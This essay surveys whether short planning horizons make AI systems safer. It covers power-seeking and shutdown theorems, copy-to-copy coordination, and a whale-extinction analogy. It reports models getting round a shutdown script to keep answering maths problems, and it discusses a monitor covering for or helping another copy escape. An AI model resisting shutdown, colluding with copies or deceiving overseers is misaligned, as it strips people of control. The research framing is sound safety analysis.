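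A fixed horizon protects less as progress shortens payback periods. Suppose one way of gaining power has a payback period of 8 hours for a system today, and progress halves that period every year. A one-hour horizon would be short enough for three years. After that, developers would have to halve the horizon every year too, and they would need to know how fast the payback period was falling.

Resisting shutdown can benefit a system much sooner than gathering power can, because the system only has to continue what it is already doing. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, a state one step away was enough to give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown at any γ above 0.

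A model can have reason to resist shutdown even when its horizon is only a few steps long. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the script and answered further problems in 88 to 95% of runs. The remaining problems were only a few steps away, so finishing the list was reason enough to stay on.

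It is less clear that these models valued staying on. They had instructions to finish the task and no reason to think that the shutdown served any purpose. When the instructions also asked them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply, and also when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If self-preservation had been the motive, being told this should have made resistance more likely.

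Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern. The experiment is weak evidence about how future systems would behave in a dangerous situation, but it shows that behaviour resembling shutdown resistance can occur without a long horizon.

How much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown does depend on its patience. Thornley (2024) proves a theorem about this in *The shutdown problem*, using a number that measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. In a given situation, a patient agent is willing to accept a number lower by some amount at an earlier step for a larger gain later, and it will refuse a number higher by the same amount at the earlier step if the later loss is large enough.

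The agent's choice depends on how it ranks carrying on as usual against being shut down just before the later step. If it prefers to carry on, it likes the plan with the early sacrifice and the larger later gain even more, so it would make that sacrifice to stay on and collect the gain. If it prefers shutdown, it would turn down the extra amount to bring about shutdown rather than take it and suffer the later loss. An indifferent agent would make either sacrifice. For a given later gain or loss, a more patient agent will give up more.

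The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, that its rankings are transitive, and that they do not depend on what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when shutdown happens. It shows that situations exist in which the agent would give something up to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, but not how common they are or whether the agent would be able to do so.

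Thornley's example is an agent that tries to discover facts. If it would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, it will give up 50 facts at step 1 to avoid being shut down before step 2. With a constant discount factor, the most it will give up is 101γ:

| γ | Most facts it will give up at step 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90 |

Steep discounting therefore helps if interfering with the button would make the agent sacrifice more progress on its goals than it is willing to give up. Interfering always takes some time away from those goals. Thornley calls training impatient agents a promising approach, but its success depends mainly on whether people can keep the sacrifice above that limit. A more capable agent would probably find ways to interfere that require less sacrifice.

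Developers could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be enough, because the dislike might cover only methods that came up in training, such as blocking someone's way to the button, and not others, such as building a decoy. A patient agent would be willing to give up more to find a method that training had missed.

### Whether anything else ties the system to the future

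A system can care only about the present and still act as if it cared about later. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward now and reduces its successor's reward by 10 in the next round. An agent that counts only the current round should press the button, so if it doesn't, it is acting as if it cared about the next round too.

The agent may not know which round it is in. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes 10 from every agent after round 1,000. If the agent assigns probability p to already being past that round, pressing is worth 1 − 10p to it, so it should refrain when p exceeds 10%. An AI system that cannot tell training from deployment is in a similar position. It may behave in deployment the way training rewarded, or in training the way deployment would reward.

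Successive copies of an agent may also coordinate. In the original version of the game, an agent gains 1 by pressing the button and loses 10 if its predecessor pressed it. Each agent therefore gets −9 if they all press and 0 if none do. An agent that treats its predecessor's choice as settled does better by pressing, whatever that choice was. But an agent might reason that its predecessor was an identical copy and must have made the same decision. It then expects to do 9 better by refraining, although it still cares only about its own round.

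Such cooperation is fragile. Suppose a firm uses a system to trade shares that maximizes only the current day's profit, and runs a fresh copy every day. Each copy would earn more if yesterday's copy had prepared a good trade for it. But today's copy can take that profit without preparing anything for tomorrow, and yesterday's copy can no longer do anything about it. The cooperation lasts only if every copy treats its own choice as reflecting what the others do.

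Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning should in theory favour agents that do not return such favours. It is not much reassured by this, because an agent that had gained full control of the reward system could repay its earlier helpers while giving up very little. Even a slight inclination to honour good bargains might then be enough to make it repay them. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers designing agents that always treat other copies' choices as fixed. But such an agent might have a reason to change its own design, because it could do better by becoming one that cooperates.

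Developers can also select for long-horizon behaviour without meaning to. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) imagines 100 stamp-collecting systems whose training updates them every 10 days. Every 50 days, the developers replace the 50 worst performers with copies of the 50 best. Suppose one system makes an investment that lowers its score by 1 in the first ten days and raises it by 0.3 in each of the next four ten-day periods. The first update reflects only the loss, but over the 50 days the system is 0.2 ahead, so the selection step favours it. *Non-myopia stories* cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding this kind of outer loop sometimes produced agents that acted for the longer term. Companies select in a similar way when they keep the models that do best over months of use.

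Even with these possibilities, a short-sighted system is less dangerous than one with a long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that copies of such a system generally share no common goal, since each cares about its own reward, and that it would take little to satisfy many of them. The paper predicts that such systems will be easier to defend against at first, but will pose an enormous risk of loss of control once they are far more capable than people.

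### What impatience can destroy

An agent that doesn't value an option has no reason to keep it for anyone else. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even the sole owner of a slow-growing species can maximise profit by harvesting it to extinction, if the owner's discount rate is higher than the rate at which the species can grow.

Suppose a whale population grows by 5% a year when very small and more slowly as it nears the most the ocean can support. It starts at that maximum, catching whales costs nothing, and the price never changes. The owner can catch some whales now and then take each year's growth forever. A whale left in the sea is an option to catch it or its descendants later, so the owner should keep one more whale only if the yearly growth it adds, as a fraction of a whale, is greater than the discount rate.

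| Discount rate | Share of whales the owner keeps | Yearly catch afterwards, as a share of the maximum | Value, compared with catching all the whales now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 1.20% | 1.80 |
| 2% | 30% | 1.05% | 1.23 |
| 3% | 20% | 0.80% | 1.07 |
| 4% | 10% | 0.45% | 1.01 |
| 5% or more | none | none | 1.00 |

At 8.4%, the average cost of capital in Gormsen and Huber's data, the owner would kill every whale. Even at 4%, keeping a tenth of the whales is worth only about 1% more to the owner than keeping none, though anyone who wants whales to exist a century from now needs the owner to keep some.

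The result depends on assumptions about costs and benefits. If the last whales are hard to find, catching them may cost more than they are worth, and the species survives. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, find that when benefits do not rise in proportion to the catch, a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction the best choice only if the starting population is small. For example, if buyers want only a certain number of whales a year and the population can supply that number forever, the owner gains nothing by catching more.

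An AI system with a short horizon could treat a company's reserves, equipment or reputation in the same way. If its goals are good, a longer horizon is better, because a short one leads it to run down things that people will need. If its goals are bad, shortening the horizon from decades to months may only replace a slow danger with a faster one. A short enough horizon leaves the system too little time to do much damage, but how short it must be depends on the system's capability. A very capable system might do a great deal of harm in a few hours.

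### How useful a short-sighted system can be

Thornley argues that less patient agents are generally less useful. An agent that never gives up anything now for a larger gain at the next step would look to people as if it were "flailing wildly", because each of its actions may last only a moment. Making it more useful means making it more patient, and a more patient agent will give up more to influence its shutdown.

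Redwood Research is more optimistic about a system that cares only about the score for its current action. With the usual single undiscounted reward at the end of a task, every action along the way receives the same score, so the system does best on each action by helping later ones succeed. In ordinary use, it would do the same work as a system that cared about the whole task. It might also be safer, since taking over in a single action is almost impossible.

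The two positions are easier to reconcile because they assume different sources of foresight. Thornley's agent has to look ahead for itself, whereas the foresight comes from the final reward in Redwood Research's case and from the overseer in MONA. A short-sighted system can therefore be useful as long as its score reflects the later value of its current actions. This is hard when nobody can judge that value in time. For example, a business plan is easier to evaluate after a year of trading than on the day the system writes it.

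Much safety research seems to suit short-sighted systems because people can check the results soon. They can run a new test, confirm a bug in monitoring software or repeat a short experiment within hours. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that monitors another copy of itself. If the monitor pursues only its own reward, it gains nothing by covering for the other copy and risks a low score if developers find out. A monitor with long-term goals might help the other copy escape.

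This advantage lasts only while developers can recognise the attacks. Once an attack is too subtle for them to identify, even with help from other AI systems, the prospect of reward no longer gives the monitor an incentive to report it. Research on controlling much more capable systems has the same weakness, because years may pass before anyone knows whether an idea works. A system optimising for an immediate good score may then produce whatever looks convincing at the time.

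Long-range forecasting is a particularly clear case, since developers must wait ten years to score a ten-year forecast. One way around this is a chain of short forecasts, in which the system repeatedly predicts what it will forecast a month later and developers score each prediction when the month is over. If every prediction is accurate, today's forecast should match the later, better-informed ones. But until the ten years are up, the predictions have been checked only against each other, so they can all be consistent with a wrong answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research discusses how to get long-term forecasts from short-sighted systems in *Recursive forecasting* (2026).

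### Objections to the theorems that do not depend on the horizon

Some critics doubt that even patient AI systems would gather dangerous amounts of power. Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems do not support the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is the claim that matters most for catastrophic risk. An agent could want more options in order to benefit people or save the whales.

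Part of the criticism is that Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown but also need a claim about resources. An agent that resists shutdown is dangerous mainly if it is already doing something harmful. The horizon does matter for the claim about resources, because Turner and colleagues' conjecture about gathering them is limited to discount factors close to 1. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not cover agents that discount steeply.

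Thorstad also asks what would happen if developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep but could never leave. By the theorems' reasoning, most reward functions would favour going there. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown, which also relies on counting states, is unconvincing too.

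Steeper discounting weakens this effect, but the model is still unrealistic because it treats sheep-counting states as separate prizes. Suppose that one door leads to a room with 4 states and another to a Dreamland with 96, that the agent can move freely or stay put once inside, and that rewards are random. As γ approaches 1, the agent chooses Dreamland 96% of the time, because that is the chance that the highest-reward state is there. At γ = 0, it compares only the two states just inside the doors and chooses each door half of the time.

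Thorstad's last objection is that swapping rewards in the proofs counts possible goals that oppose shutdown, but does not show that an agent could easily have ended up with one. A person who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but listing more possible crimes does not make any of them more likely. Training also shapes an agent's goals, so the possible goals are not equally probable. The same objection applies to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely.

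None of this shows that a short horizon makes a system safe. The theorems that Thorstad examines hold at every discount factor below 1, and most of his objections would apply equally to patient and impatient agents. The objections are more relevant to whether a short horizon is worth the lost performance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that technical solutions to shutdown resistance can greatly reduce a system's performance, and that whether to accept this loss depends on how much the system would otherwise resist. If patient systems would rarely resist, developers who shorten the horizon give up performance for little extra safety.
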